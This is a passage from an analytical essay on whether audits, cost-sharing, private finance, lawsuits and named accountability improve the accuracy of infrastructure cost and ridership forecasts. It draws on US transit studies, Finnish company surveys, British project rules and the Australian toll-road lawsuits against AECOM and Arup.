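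The auditor then separates forecast error from changes in scope and prices. Suppose a tram line is approved with a forecast cost of £100 million and ends up costing £150 million. Inflation accounts for £12 million of the overrun, and an extra station that the city requested after approval accounts for £10 million. The remaining £28 million is forecast error, or £38 million if the auditor decides that the sponsor should have foreseen the station. The auditor also has to judge how much of the inflation to exclude, because delays expose a project to higher prices and may themselves be forecasting errors.

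An outside auditor is less likely than the project team to excuse the sponsor, but the team knows more about what went wrong. Later sponsors and approvers can learn from the audit only if they see the report.

### Deterrence and learning

Audits could improve later forecasts through deterrence and learning. Sponsors may exaggerate less if they expect their forecasts to be checked, and forecasters may estimate better if they see past results.

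The timing of an improvement can help distinguish deterrence from learning. If a ministry announces audits in 2027 and the first results arrive in 2034, any improvement in the forecasts made in 2028 must come from deterrence or some other change, because nobody has learned anything from the audits yet. Learning could improve forecasts only after the results arrived. Forecasters whose own projects had not been audited could also learn from the results, if they could read the reports.

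Deterrence and learning should also affect forecast errors differently. Deterrence discourages deliberate exaggeration, so it reduces bias, but it may also lead sponsors to pad their estimates. Learning should reduce bias too, and it should narrow the spread of errors by making forecasts reflect the differences between projects more closely.

### What companies say they gain

Auditing finished projects is common among large companies. *Post-Completion Auditing of Capital Investments and Organizational Learning* (Huikku 2009) cites surveys in which between 76 and 98 percent of large British and American companies did it, compared with 71 percent in Italy and 41 percent in Norway. Huikku interviewed managers at the 30 largest manufacturers in Finland between 2002 and 2004. Sixteen of the companies audited their investments systematically, four did so occasionally and ten never did. The ten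 relied instead on production figures, site visits and experienced staff, which seemed to be enough for smaller companies with few large or repeated investments.

Managers at the 16 companies rated possible uses of audits from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (very significant):

| Use of the audit | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Measuring the project's performance | 3.9 |
| Making investment proposals more realistic | 3.5 |
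| Learning for future investments | 3.3 |
| Improving the investment process | 2.6 |
| Evaluating staff | 2.0 |
| Deciding on corrections to the project | 1.8 |
| Deciding whether to abandon the project | 1.0 |

When Huikku asked further, most of the managers who had rated the use in the second row highly turned out to mean learning rather than deterrence. Managers at only five companies thought audits discouraged deliberate optimism. Those at the other 11 did not consider exaggeration a problem, partly because large proposals had to pass several rounds of questioning before approval.

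The managers gave more specific examples of learning. They said audits had taught them what payback to expect, which suppliers to use again and how many people a project needed. Paper companies had learned how long a new machine makes poor-quality paper after it starts up, which affects expected income in the first months. A reference class would also supply some of this information, but a planner could not learn about the start-up period from a percentage overrun.

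This evidence consists of opinions, often from the people in charge of investment control. Huikku did not compare forecast errors before and after companies adopted audits, or between companies with and without them. A 1993 survey by Robert Chenhall and Deigan Morris, which Huikku also cites, suggests that feedback from audits helped managers define new projects mainly when operating conditions were fairly certain. A company building its fifth paper machine can learn more from past projects than a city building its only tram line.

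American researchers have looked for an effect of audits in company accounts. Myers, Gordon and Hamer (1991) related audits to firm performance. Audits should be most useful when managers know more about a project than the people who fund it, and Gordon and Smith considered the role of this asymmetric information in *Postauditing capital expenditures and firm performance* (1992). But firm performance is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Well-run companies may be both more profitable and more likely to audit, and an audit can raise profits by improving operations without making forecasts more accurate.

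### Do reviews help managers to stop bad projects?

None of the 16 Finnish companies could recall ending a project because of an audit. By the time an audit takes place, the company has spent the money, and managers have usually learned of any trouble from routine reports. One finance director said that correcting a project at that stage comes too late.

A review during a project comes early enough to affect it, but can lead managers to stop a project worth continuing. Demek, Thornock and colleagues, in *Looking to the Past or to the Future*, gave 297 accounting students information about a project under way. In one version, returns so far were below the original forecast, but the expected overall return was above it. The students could continue the project or sell it to another firm for about what the company had first expected it to be worth.

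Continuing was the better choice, because past returns don't affect what the project will earn. But students whose report featured the early shortfall were less likely to continue, and they gave up about 8 percent of the potential return by selling. Demek and colleagues found the same effect among experienced decision makers recruited online.

People often make the opposite mistake and keep spending on a failing project because they have already spent so much. Demek and colleagues attribute the difference to the option to sell without a loss, which rarely exists for a half-built railway. For a company that has this option, the experiment suggests that a mid-project report should present the updated forecast at least as prominently as the shortfall.

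### Why sponsors write their own audits

The people responsible for a project often write its audit or supply most of the material, because they have the records and can explain them. They may hide problems from an auditor who seems to be looking for someone to blame. Several of the Finnish companies used audits informally to judge managers but avoided making this an official aim. An executive at one said, "We do not want to put that aim on paper."

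Only one of the 16 companies ever linked audits to formal bonuses. Companies pay bonuses annually, and an audit may come years after the forecast. But a finance director said the outcomes of earlier projects affected a manager's credibility, so managers who hoped to propose another investment still had some reason to be careful.

Sponsors who audit their own projects can choose a flattering way to measure the result. When they audited a project, nine of the Finnish companies replaced the original forecast of future income with a new one. Suppose a machine was supposed to earn €10 million a year for ten years but earns only €6 million in the first. If its manager now predicts €10.5 million for each of the other nine years, the total is €100.5 million and the investment appears to be on target. The other companies compared only results to date.

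Some companies also made little use of the audits they had. Huikku found that reports were sometimes badly filed, hard to obtain or sent to only a few people, and that nobody systematically followed up their recommendations. An Italian survey he cites found that companies that audited mainly to learn tended to make a central department responsible for the audits. Such a department can pass lessons from one division to another, which a project team has little reason to do.

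### What happened after Pickrell's study

The best-documented government audits concern US public transport. *A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell, 1992) examined the forecasts that had led officials in eight cities to choose rail over other options. It followed a 1990 government report by the same author, the transport economist Donald Pickrell, on the first ten major lines built with federal money. Costs exceeded the estimates by an average of 77 percent, and only one of the nine projects with a cost estimate came within 20 percent of it. When the Federal Transit Administration updated the passenger figures in 2007, the lines were carrying an average of 42 percent of the riders forecast.

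Pickrell partly blamed a federal grant programme that did not hold cities to account for their forecasts. Pickrell's report damaged the programme's reputation for decades. A transit professional quoted in Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* recalled "some really horrendous misses."

The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) later repeated the comparison of forecasts with results in studies dated 2003, 2007 and 2020. Since 2001 it has also required the sponsor of each large project to write a before-and-after study as a condition of the grant. The sponsor must keep its forecasts on file, survey passengers about two years after the project opens, compare the results with the forecasts and explain the differences. Congress made this requirement law in 2005.

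The figures in the table come from the Federal Transit Administration, except the 34 percent, which was calculated from the agency's list of project costs. The cost columns compare totals for all the projects in a study. The last column is an average across projects.

| Study | Projects | Cost against early estimate | Cost against estimate at grant agreement | Riders as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
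| 1990 | 10 | +105% | not reported | 42% |
| 2003 | 21 | not comparable | +14% | 67% |
| 2007 | 21 | not comparable | +15% | 72% |
| 2020 | 29 | +34% | −2% | 92% |

Early cost estimates for transit projects have probably improved since 1990, but by much less than the Federal Transit Administration's comparison implies. The agency reports enormous overruns in the 1990 study and a slight underrun in the 2020 study. The 1990 study measured from the estimate at the start of preliminary engineering, while the later studies measured from the estimate at the signing of the grant agreement, often several years later. By then, sponsors in the 2020 study had raised their estimates by 36 percent in total. As in Norway, much of the cost growth came before the estimate that the government used as its baseline.

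The average overrun against early estimates didn't fall steadily either. It was 77 percent in the 1990 study, 21 percent in 2003, 40 percent in 2007 and 54 percent in 2020. The studies treated inflation differently, and two extreme cases raise the latest figure. The cost of a busway near Hartford, Connecticut, rose from $88 million to $546 million, and that of a light rail extension in Pittsburgh from $110 million to $514 million. The median overrun was 18 percent in the 2020 study, down from at least 30 percent in the 1990 study.

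Of the 29 projects, 25 finished within 10 percent of the cost estimated at the grant agreement. But nine matched the estimate to the nearest million dollars, which forecasting skill alone is unlikely to explain. Sponsors may have spent whatever remained in the reserve or trimmed the project to fit the budget. The FTA also credits larger reserves, its own oversight and a rule that sponsors must cover any later increase without federal money. Each of these could reduce overruns without improving forecasts.

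### Did passenger forecasts improve?

The baseline for the passenger figures changed in a similar way. The three earlier studies used forecasts for about 20 years ahead, while the 2020 study used forecasts for the opening year. Forecasts over a shorter period are easier to get right because population, jobs and the rest of the transport network have less time to change.

Sponsors also had less reason to exaggerate the opening-year figures, because the FTA used only the long-range forecasts to score these projects for funding. Some sponsors gave the opening-year forecasts little attention. So the 92 percent in the table does not measure the accuracy of the forecasts that helped the projects win their grants.

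The same study lists long-range forecasts for 24 of the lines. About two years after opening, those lines carried 56 percent of the passengers that sponsors had forecast for the long term, and they still had many years to attract more. The 2003 and 2007 studies, which projected passenger numbers on older lines forward to the forecast year, found 57 and 59 percent of forecast ridership. If the newer lines keep growing, they will do better than the older ones, but it is too early to know by how much.

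Even the opening-year forecasts, which had low bias, were often inaccurate. Passenger numbers averaged 8 percent below forecast, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Only 13 of the 27 forecasts came within 20 percent. Houston's Southeast line carried a third of the passengers forecast, and a line in Norfolk, Virginia, carried 59 percent more than forecast.

### Was it the audits?

Some of the improvement clearly came from learning. The FTA used the before-and-after studies to calibrate forecasting software called STOPS, so a city planning its first line can now draw on results from lines elsewhere. The studies also found that wrong assumptions about population and jobs had contributed to half of the 14 large errors in passenger forecasts. The FTA now asks for a forecast of how many people would use the line if it were open today, so planners don't have to predict growth.

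Another piece of software, Summit, helped reviewers find faults in sponsors' models before approval. This check is closer to the outside review discussed earlier than to an audit, although past failures gave the FTA a reason to develop the software.

However, the requirement for before-and-after studies cannot explain the first large improvement, because it began only in 2001 and the projects in the 2003 study opened between 1990 and 2002. Pickrell's report may have made sponsors more careful, but the ten lines it covered were the first of their kind in their cities, built when forecasters had almost no modern American examples to work from.

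In *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes* (2017), transport planning researcher Carole Voulgaris studied 67 projects and interviewed 13 people who had prepared or assessed applications. She found that forecasts had improved steadily, and attributed this partly to shorter construction times and a change in the purpose of forecasting. The FTA had added other criteria for choosing projects, including environmental benefits and land-use policies that support public transport. *Scaling the Summit* argues that forecasts became more accurate partly because they had less influence on which projects were chosen.

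If so, forecasts improved because sponsors had less to gain from inflating them, not because the audits increased the penalty for exaggerating or taught sponsors to forecast better.

There is also little sign that local experience helped. *Trust in forecasts*, which covers 67 projects completed between 1983 and 2012, reports no significant link between forecast accuracy and whether a city had built the same kind of line before. Cities may build too rarely to learn from their own results, in which case a national collection of audits would be more useful than a local one. But with only 67 projects, the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

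The before-and-after studies are less informative about deterrence because project sponsors write them. Sponsors attributed errors in passenger forecasts to causes including demographics, unfinished bus changes, faulty models and poor quality control. None listed deliberate slanting, which had been the second most common explanation for rail in the tally by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Slanting may have become rare, but a sponsor is also unlikely to admit to it in a report for the agency that may fund its next project.

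### Publishing the record of each forecaster

In 2005 Congress also told the FTA to report every year on the accuracy of each contractor's cost and passenger estimates. Transport agencies could then hire firms with good records. The law requires the FTA to consider the contractor's role in the project and events outside the contractor's control.

The first reports could only record forecasts and name the firms behind them, because none of the projects had opened. The 2020 study gives later results for four projects from the Federal Transit Administration's 2007 report. AECOM forecast 34,300 daily passengers for the opening year of a light rail line between Minneapolis and St Paul, which later carried 40,400. URS estimated that the line would cost $932 million, and it cost $926 million. In Salt Lake City, the transit authority itself forecast 5,303 daily passengers for the Mid-Jordan line,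 which carried 7,400. Parsons made the first cost estimate of $354 million, which proved far off. A streetcar line in Portland, Oregon, cost $149 million against an early estimate of $152 million, but it carried 2,500 passengers a day instead of the 8,100 first forecast.

The fourth project, a commuter railway in Orlando, exposed a flaw in the scheme. AECOM forecast 3,619 passengers a day at opening and 10,676 in 2030. The opening figure seemed to include an extra cut of 55 percent that the FTA could not explain. The agency warned that its rules might encourage this, because a high long-range forecast helped a project win funding, while a low opening-year forecast made the contractor look accurate or the line look successful. The first phase opened five years late and carried only 3,200 passengers a day, fewer than even the low opening forecast.

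Contractors also depend on population figures and service plans from local agencies, so a bad forecast may not be their fault. The FTA expected firms to respond by recording more clearly who had supplied each input. Those records would be useful in any later audit, even if nobody used the ratings.

The small number of projects per firm is a harder problem to fix. With a spread of 32 percentage points, two firms with ten finished projects each would need average errors about 28 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. The four federal studies cover only 81 projects, and many firms worked on them. The Federal Transit Administration was still preparing these assessments in its *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2010), but a client would need decades of results to distinguish a skilled firm from a lucky one. Published records work better for forecasters who make many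 similar forecasts and learn the results quickly.

### British audits and the problem of benefits

Britain requires an evaluation of every major government project, but a review in April 2025 found good evaluation plans for only 34 percent of them. The UK Government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) covers a portfolio of 213 projects with a lifetime cost of £996 billion. Departments must now publish the business cases of these projects, including the evaluation plans, and enter each evaluation in a public register. A further review is due by March 2028.

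Publishing a forecast makes it harder for a sponsor to substitute a later version, because outsiders can see the original, but it does not ensure that anyone compares that forecast with the project's results.

The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which oversees major projects, updated its rules for reviewing finished projects in August 2026. Under NISTA's *Gate Review 5*, the department first reviews the project itself, and an outside team then uses that review as evidence for its own. The outside review typically happens around the time the project team hands over to the people who will run the service, and again 6 to 12 months later. Reviewers check whether the project's costs and benefits have been compared with those in the full business case and the differences explained. For major projects, the results go to senior officials and the Treasury, so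 approvers can use them.

NISTA updated its guidance on benefits, *Assurance of benefits realisation in major projects* (2016), on the same day. The guidance's page describes it as help for reviewers who want to examine benefits more closely. An earlier version, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Assurance of Benefits Realisation in Major Projects* (2021), says reviewers need this help because project teams often give benefits a low priority. Teams do so because most benefits appear late, circumstances change in the meantime, and another team or even another department may be responsible for them.

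A new school, for example, may take years to improve exam results, and by then the staff who wrote the forecast have often moved on. An auditor also has to estimate what the results would have been without the school, which is much harder than adding up construction costs. The American studies avoid this difficulty by counting passengers, but a passenger who used to take the bus benefits less than one who had no way to travel.

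Audits cover only projects that were approved, so selection affects the average error they record. If a sponsor underestimates the benefits of a good project and the approver rejects it, nobody builds it and nobody discovers the error. Forecasters who learn only from audits will therefore see many projects that disappointed and few whose benefits they underestimated, which could eventually make them too cautious.

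## Does making sponsors and forecasters pay for errors work?

An audit can show that a forecast was wrong, but the sponsor doesn't pay for the error unless another rule requires it. A government can make sponsors share the cost of overruns or require private investors to risk their own money, and investors who lose that money can sue the forecaster. Each of these measures makes a misleading forecast less profitable for someone involved. But sponsors of half-built projects can often expect a bailout, and private investors have accepted greatly inflated traffic forecasts for toll roads. The lawsuits that followed drove some firms out of forecasting, but there is no clear sign that forecasts improved.

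### Sharing the cost of an overrun

In the 2000s, the Department for Transport proposed giving local sponsors, such as the authority behind the English tram line, a financial stake in their projects. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, a local authority would have to contribute at least 10 percent of a scheme's cost, or 25 percent for light rail, before the Department admitted the scheme to its funding programme. The budget would include an extra risk allowance equal to half the optimism uplift. If costs rose, the authority would pay at least half of any increase within that allowance and all of any increase beyond it.

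The US government fixes its grant for a large public transport project when it signs the agreement, and the local sponsor pays for any later cost increase.

Suppose a sponsor forecasts that a project will cost 100 but knows it will cost 140. The project is worth 45 to the local area, and the sponsor contributes 10 at the start. The sponsor's gain depends on who pays the overrun of 40.

| Rule for the overrun | Sponsor pays in total | Sponsor's gain |
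|---|---|---|
| Central government pays all of it | 10 | 35 |
| Each pays half | 30 | 15 |
| Each pays half of the first 20, sponsor pays the rest | 40 | 5 |
| Sponsor pays all of it | 50 | −5 |

The third rule follows the British proposal, with a risk allowance of 20. The initial contribution discourages projects that local people hardly value, but it does little to encourage an honest forecast, because the sponsor pays it whether or not the forecast is true. The sponsor's share of the overrun affects the forecast more.

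Even a half share may be too small. A sponsor that honestly forecast 140 and contributed 10 percent would gain 31, but only if the approver still funded the project. If the low forecast were certain to win approval, a sponsor facing a half share would therefore prefer it unless the honest forecast had at least a 48 percent chance of approval. Under the stricter British formula, the honest forecast would need only a 16 percent chance.

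A fixed grant can also encourage padding. Suppose the government sets its grant at 90 percent of the forecast cost, and a project will cost 140. A sponsor who forecasts honestly receives 126 and pays the remaining 14. If the sponsor pads the forecast to 155, the grant rises to 139.5 and the sponsor pays only 0.5. Sponsors who are sure of approval therefore gain by forecasting too high, but those competing for approval still have a reason to forecast low.

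The fixed grant may help explain why American sponsors raised their estimates so much before signing the grant agreement and then finished slightly under budget. They had good reason to include every likely cost before the grant became fixed, though that may have made the final estimate only more cautious, not more accurate. The rule gave them no such reason when they made the earlier estimates that cities used to choose their projects.

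Edinburgh's tram project suggests that a capped grant does not always make a sponsor careful. The council bore the risk of any overrun, yet its company, TIE, still removed the allowance for optimism. The council ended up having to find £276 million instead of the £45 million it had planned. The threat of a large bill would not have led TIE's managers to correct the forecast if they believed it, and they would not be paying the bill themselves.

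Flyvbjerg recommends a different way to make local sponsors bear the cost. National governments would replace grants tied to specific types of project with a single sum that each local government could spend as it chose. A city that overspent on a tram would then have less for schools or roads.

The drawback is that a city has little reason to pay for benefits that go to people elsewhere. Suppose a rail link costs 140 and is worth 45 to the city and 120 to the rest of the country. The link is worthwhile nationally, but the city would not build it with its own money. The same problem arises whenever a government raises the local share, so a rule that improves forecasts could also stop some good projects.

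### When the sponsor expects a rescue

The sponsor in the table loses 5 if it has to pay the whole overrun. If it thinks there is a chance r that the government will pay instead, its expected gain is 40r − 5, so it expects to profit from the low forecast whenever r is above one in eight.

By the time a government has to decide whether to rescue a project, a rescue is often sensible. If it has spent 100 on a railway that is worthless unfinished, and spending another 40 would produce benefits of 90, it should spend the 40. Later sponsors will notice the rescue, though, and may expect one themselves. Governments would get better forecasts if sponsors believed that no rescue would come, but each government has a good reason to make an exception for its current project.

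Sponsors can make a rescue more likely by starting construction early. Joe Cahill, the New South Wales premier who championed the Sydney Opera House, reportedly told his people to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". A 1960 act required Parliament to amend the law each time the budget rose by 10 percent. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, this requirement did not stop promoters and contractors from supporting estimates that were too low.

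Denmark rescued its Great Belt rail tunnel less visibly. Taxpayers had underwritten the tunnel's debt after being told that its benefits would cover its costs. Construction cost 120 percent more than forecast in real terms, and the tunnel was not financially viable even before it opened. Flyvbjerg reports that Danish legislators officially opposed cross-subsidies but used revenue from a nearby motorway bridge to pay for the tunnel.

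### Private money at risk

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend that governments approve a large project only if private financiers will provide at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. Investors who could lose money have reason to examine the forecasts carefully, and banks often commission their own. The researchers say the one-third minimum comes from practical experience, but they do not derive it from data.

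Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) repeated the advice in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam. They argued that a government guarantee makes borrowing look cheaper only because it moves the risk from lenders to taxpayers.

Private investors do not always check forecasts well. The Channel Tunnel was privately owned, yet its revenue was only half the forecast. The share price of its owner, Eurotunnel, more than tripled between the flotation in 1987 and the first news of overruns about eighteen months later. It then fell by two thirds, and by two thirds again when the revenue forecasts also proved wrong. Investors' capital was at risk only while they held the shares, so those who sold early made money from a bad forecast.

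A federal review of 14 Australian toll roads found that first-year traffic averaged 45 percent below forecast and was still 19 percent below after six years, according to *Private toll roads are supposed to save taxpayers’ money*. By contrast, Frontier Economics' *Expecting unexpected* (2014) reports that forecasts for toll-free roads show no strong tendency to be too high. The toll roads' worse record suggests that private money is not enough to make forecasts realistic.

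Tolls also make traffic harder to forecast. In *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts?* (2014), the transport researcher Phil Goodwin recalls warning with David Hensher ten years earlier that standard methods were likely to overestimate toll revenue. One reason was that drivers differ in how much they will pay to save time. If nine drivers would each pay $3 for a faster trip and a tenth would pay $33, the average is $6. A model that used only the average would predict that all ten would pay a $5 toll, when only one would. An investor who hired a second firm could get the same error if that firm used the same method.

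The Clem Jones Tunnel (Clem7) in Brisbane opened in March 2010. Its backers had raised about A$700 million from shareholders and A$1.4 billion in loans. The engineering firm AECOM had forecast traffic of about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after opening. The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) reports that traffic averaged 24,000 a day in the first six months of tolling. The companies that owned the tunnel were insolvent by February 2011.

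The people who shaped the forecast were not necessarily the ones who would lose most if it was wrong. The bidding consortium included construction companies, which stood to earn money from building the tunnel however many drivers used it. The offer document for shareholders included AECOM's "base" forecast but not the lower one AECOM had prepared for lenders. One lender sued over its losses even though the lenders had seen the lower forecast.

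Private finance moved much of the loss away from taxpayers, and Brisbane still got its tunnel. But private finance does not always protect taxpayers fully. One Australian concession let the toll company defer payments to the government if its rate of return fell below 10 percent. In Germany, a private consortium was too optimistic about its software for charging lorries, and the delay cost the government €156 million a month in lost tolls. Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions*, written for the Australian government, adds that failures can discourage investors from financing later projects.

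### Why the most optimistic bidder wins

Governments usually award a toll road to the company that offers the best terms, such as the largest payment or the smallest subsidy. A company that expects more traffic can offer more, so the winner tends to be the bidder with the highest forecast. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it works much like the optimizer's curse that arises when an approver chooses among projects. PPIAF's *Delusion, Distortion, and Curses* (2016), a guide from an infrastructure advisory body linked to the World Bank, classes the winner's curse as an unintended source of bias.

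The earlier study of 183 roads allows a rough estimate of this effect. Half of those forecasts missed by more than 20 percent, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 percent if the errors are normally distributed. With three honest bidders, the highest forecast would be about 25 percent too high on average, so traffic would fall 20 percent short of it. With six, the shortfall would be about 28 percent.

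This is large enough to explain the 19 percent shortfall that remained on the Australian roads after six years, but not the 45 percent shortfall in the first year. It may also overstate the effect. Bidders often use the same population and traffic data, so their errors partly coincide, and a bidder who understands the winner's curse will offer less than its own forecast seems to justify. However, such a bidder loses to rivals who do not make this correction.

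Competition also gives bidders a reason to raise their forecasts deliberately. According to Goodwin, the Australian government listed upfront payments among these pressures, because bidders could justify them only by forecasting more revenue. Tunnels were a particular problem because they are expensive to build and the toll was already fixed, so a bidder needed a high traffic forecast to show that it could recover the cost.

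Construction contracts can have a similar effect on cost forecasts. A contractor who expects the client to pay for later changes can bid less than the work will cost and overcharge for the changes. It might, for example, bid 90 for work that costs 100, then make 15 on changes that an inexperienced client did not foresee. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this the "winner's blessing". They recommend making bidders bear the risk of delays and overruns, which would remove the prospect of compensation but not the winner's curse.

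### What investors had to prove

In May 2012, the tunnel companies' receivers, a German bank and a group of shareholders each sued AECOM over the Clem7 forecasts. All three cases settled before trial, so no court decided whether AECOM was liable. The judge's rulings on procedural disputes describe what the claimants alleged and what they would have had to prove.

A wrong forecast was not enough. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Rivercity Motorway Finance Pty Ltd v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd* (2012), the receivers and the bank claimed that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecasts and had been negligent, and that they had lost money by relying on them. They alleged that AECOM had:

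- modelled only a two-hour weekday peak and scaled up the result to cover whole days and years;
- based the scaling on roads without tolls;
- failed to check its forecasts against actual traffic on comparable toll roads.

Scaling traffic in the busiest hour up to a daily total matters because drivers have less reason to pay a toll when the free roads are quiet. If 8,000 vehicles use a road in the busiest hour, multiplying by 12 gives a forecast of 96,000 a day, while multiplying by 9 gives 72,000. The missing comparison with other toll roads is the outside view that reference class forecasting relies on. The judge noted that claimants could often show an assumption was unreasonable without showing what a reasonable one would have been.

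The shareholders used a different law, which applies to anyone who consents to the use of their material in an offer document. They had to show that AECOM's material was misleading or left out something that would have put off a reasonable investor. In *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2015), they alleged that AECOM's earlier forecasts for the city council had been about half as high, that up to A$1 million of its A$2.5 million fee depended on the consortium winning the contract, and that the offer document mentioned neither.

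An internal email showed how a forecast could become too high even if each assumption was defensible. One of AECOM's forecasters wrote that the model had about 20 key assumptions and that he had seen each one "pushed to the most favourable position for the revenue", though still within a plausible range. He thought it possible but unlikely that all of them would turn out that way. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, all 20 would turn out that way only 12 percent of the time.

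AECOM denied believing that its forecasts were unlikely to come true. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016), AECOM argued that the consortium had directed it towards favourable assumptions and had decided which forecast to show investors. Denis Johnson, a former AECOM director quoted by Goodwin, said that an adviser was not at fault if a developer asked for a forecast based on optimistic assumptions. Goodwin replied that consultants have a responsibility to the public as well as to their clients, and suggested that the profession agree on a statement of ethics. Such a statement would give forecasters some support in refusing a client, but investors may still not know which assumptions the client chose.

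### Did the lawsuits change forecasting?

AECOM settled with the receivers and the bank in 2015 for a reported A$280 million. The shareholders' case settled a year later for A$121 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016). The shareholders' legal costs were A$19.2 million. The two settlements together came to about a fifth of the money investors and lenders had put into the tunnel.

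Even a 1 percent chance of paying A$280 million should deter a firm from exaggerating to earn a success fee of A$1 million. But the payment came about ten years after the forecasts, and the forecasters may not have expected it. AECOM put the 2015 settlement at US$205 million and told its shareholders that it had no material effect on the company's results. If insurers or a parent company cover most of a settlement, it may hardly affect the people who prepare forecasts.

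The engineering firm Arup faced an A$2.2 billion claim over a second Brisbane toll road, Airport Link, after traffic reached only about a quarter of the firm's forecast. Arup's former lead forecaster agreed in court that some of the modelling was "totally and utterly absurd", according to ENR's *Arup settles $1.7B Australia toll road revenue forecast suit*. Arup then settled for an undisclosed sum, which Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts* puts at more than A$100 million. The receivers reportedly accepted because a judgment for the full claim would have bankrupted Arup. A firm cannot pay more than its assets and insurance allow, so raising the legal penalty above that amount may not deter it any further.

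Firms did respond to the lawsuits. InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reports that AECOM decided to stop forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia. If the firms with the most to lose leave the market, investors may have to rely on smaller firms that could not pay a large claim and so would have less incentive to be accurate.

Raymond Tillman, a forecasting consultant quoted by ENR, said that the Arup case had brought closer scrutiny of forecasts sooner, but that this "was happening anyway". He added that a cleverer forecaster could have avoided obvious technical errors and blamed the result on poor judgement, which is harder to punish. Lawsuits may therefore improve methods and documentation while leaving forecasters free to choose favourable assumptions. Nobody has shown that toll-road forecasts made after the settlements were more accurate than those made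 before.

Approvers could also ban success fees without having to prove that any forecast was dishonest. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that, in an American toll-road case, the investment bank Macquarie had paid the traffic forecaster a fee that depended on a successful bond issue. Macquarie later settled the claim for $38 million, according to Infrastructure Investor's *Settlement shows cost of getting traffic forecasts wrong*.

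Liability protects taxpayers less well than investors. The Clem7 claimants could show that they had lost money. But when a state-funded railway attracts few passengers, the government that paid for it may be suing over an optimistic forecast that its own officials encouraged.

### Should misleading forecasts be a crime?

Flyvbjerg argues that dismissal may be too lenient for bad forecasters, and that some should face lawsuits or even prison. He would reserve criminal penalties for people who "consistently and foreseeably" produce deceptive forecasts, and compares these penalties with those for malpractice in medicine and law. A prison sentence has an advantage over a fine because insurance cannot cover it and it does not depend on the offender's wealth.

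He cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and says there is "little doubt" that such penalties influence behaviour. But he gives no evidence that they have made project forecasts more accurate. The provision he describes sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for falsifying records and documents, and does not mention forecasts.

The main objection is that a large error is weak evidence of a lie. Suppose 100 of 1,000 forecasts are dishonest, and half of the dishonest forecasts and a tenth of the honest ones miss badly. Then 50 of the bad misses are dishonest and 90 are honest. A prosecutor who treated every bad miss as a crime would be wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

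Prosecutors would therefore need evidence of what the forecaster believed, such as the AECOM email, but even that email described each assumption as plausible. The threat of prison might also lead some honest forecasters to leave the profession and others to stop writing down their doubts, which would leave approvers with less information.

A narrower offence, such as knowingly hiding an earlier, less favourable forecast or a fee that depends on approval, would be easier to prove and less risky for honest forecasters. A forecaster could avoid prosecution by disclosing both, even if the project later failed.

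## Does holding a named person responsible improve forecasts?

Lawsuits over forecasts mostly involve private firms and come only after someone has lost money. For its own projects, the British government names an official who must answer to Parliament for delivering the project, but not for the accuracy of the forecast that won its approval. That official has often left the job before the results are known. Experiments suggest that people can forecast better when they are judged on results, but the best evidence comes from forecasters who made many short-range predictions and soon learned how accurate they were.

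### What each official answers for

A senior responsible owner is the civil servant in charge of a government project. In October 2014, the government changed its rules on evidence to Parliament so that the owners of its largest projects would answer personally to select committees. It also promised to publish their appointment letters.

Government Project Delivery's current rules, *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026), make these owners personally accountable for "delivery decisions and actions". The same duty applies to owners of departmental major projects, the next tier. Under Government Project Delivery's *GPD-PN 04/26* (2026), departments must publish those owners' letters too.

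John-Paul Marks, the head of the UK tax authority, HMRC, wrote one such letter. *Appointment as senior responsible owner for the Unity programme* (Marks, 2026) sets terms for Adrian Scott, who runs a plan to combine the staffing, finance and purchasing services of three departments. Scott must report honestly, keep costs and benefits in line with the approved business case, and recommend stopping the programme if necessary. But his accountability "relates only to implementation", and ministers answer for policy.

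If the costs or benefits change, Scott must get a new baseline approved. Suppose an owner starts with a forecast of £100 million, gets approval to raise it to £140 million and spends £138 million. The owner has followed the rules and finished under the new budget, and nothing in the letter requires the owner to explain the original forecast.

The letter also requires Scott to secure approval for the business case and champion the expected benefits. He must therefore both report bad news and win support, the usual conflict of interest for a sponsor.

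The accounting officer is normally the department's most senior civil servant and answers to Parliament for its spending. For the largest projects, this official assesses whether the spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value for money, and publishes a summary. If a project fails any of these four standards, the accounting officer must ask the minister for a written direction before going ahead. The direction makes the minister responsible for the decision, and the National Audit Office receives a copy. An official who doubts a forecast can therefore object on the record without blocking an elected minister.

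| Official | What the official answers for | How the forecast comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Senior responsible owner | Delivery and honest reporting | Must keep to the approved figures or get new ones approved |
| Accounting officer | Lawful, proper, feasible spending that gives good value | Relies on the figures to judge feasibility and value |
| Minister | The policy and the decision to proceed | Relies on officials' advice |

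None of the three certifies that the forecast is unbiased or likely to come true.

### Who is still in post when the results arrive?

The defence minister Luke Pollard gave Parliament figures on how long the owners of major defence programmes had served (Pollard 2025, *Defence*). The average was 0.5 years in 2015/16, between 1.3 and 1.9 years in each of the next eight years, and 2.1 years in 2024/25.

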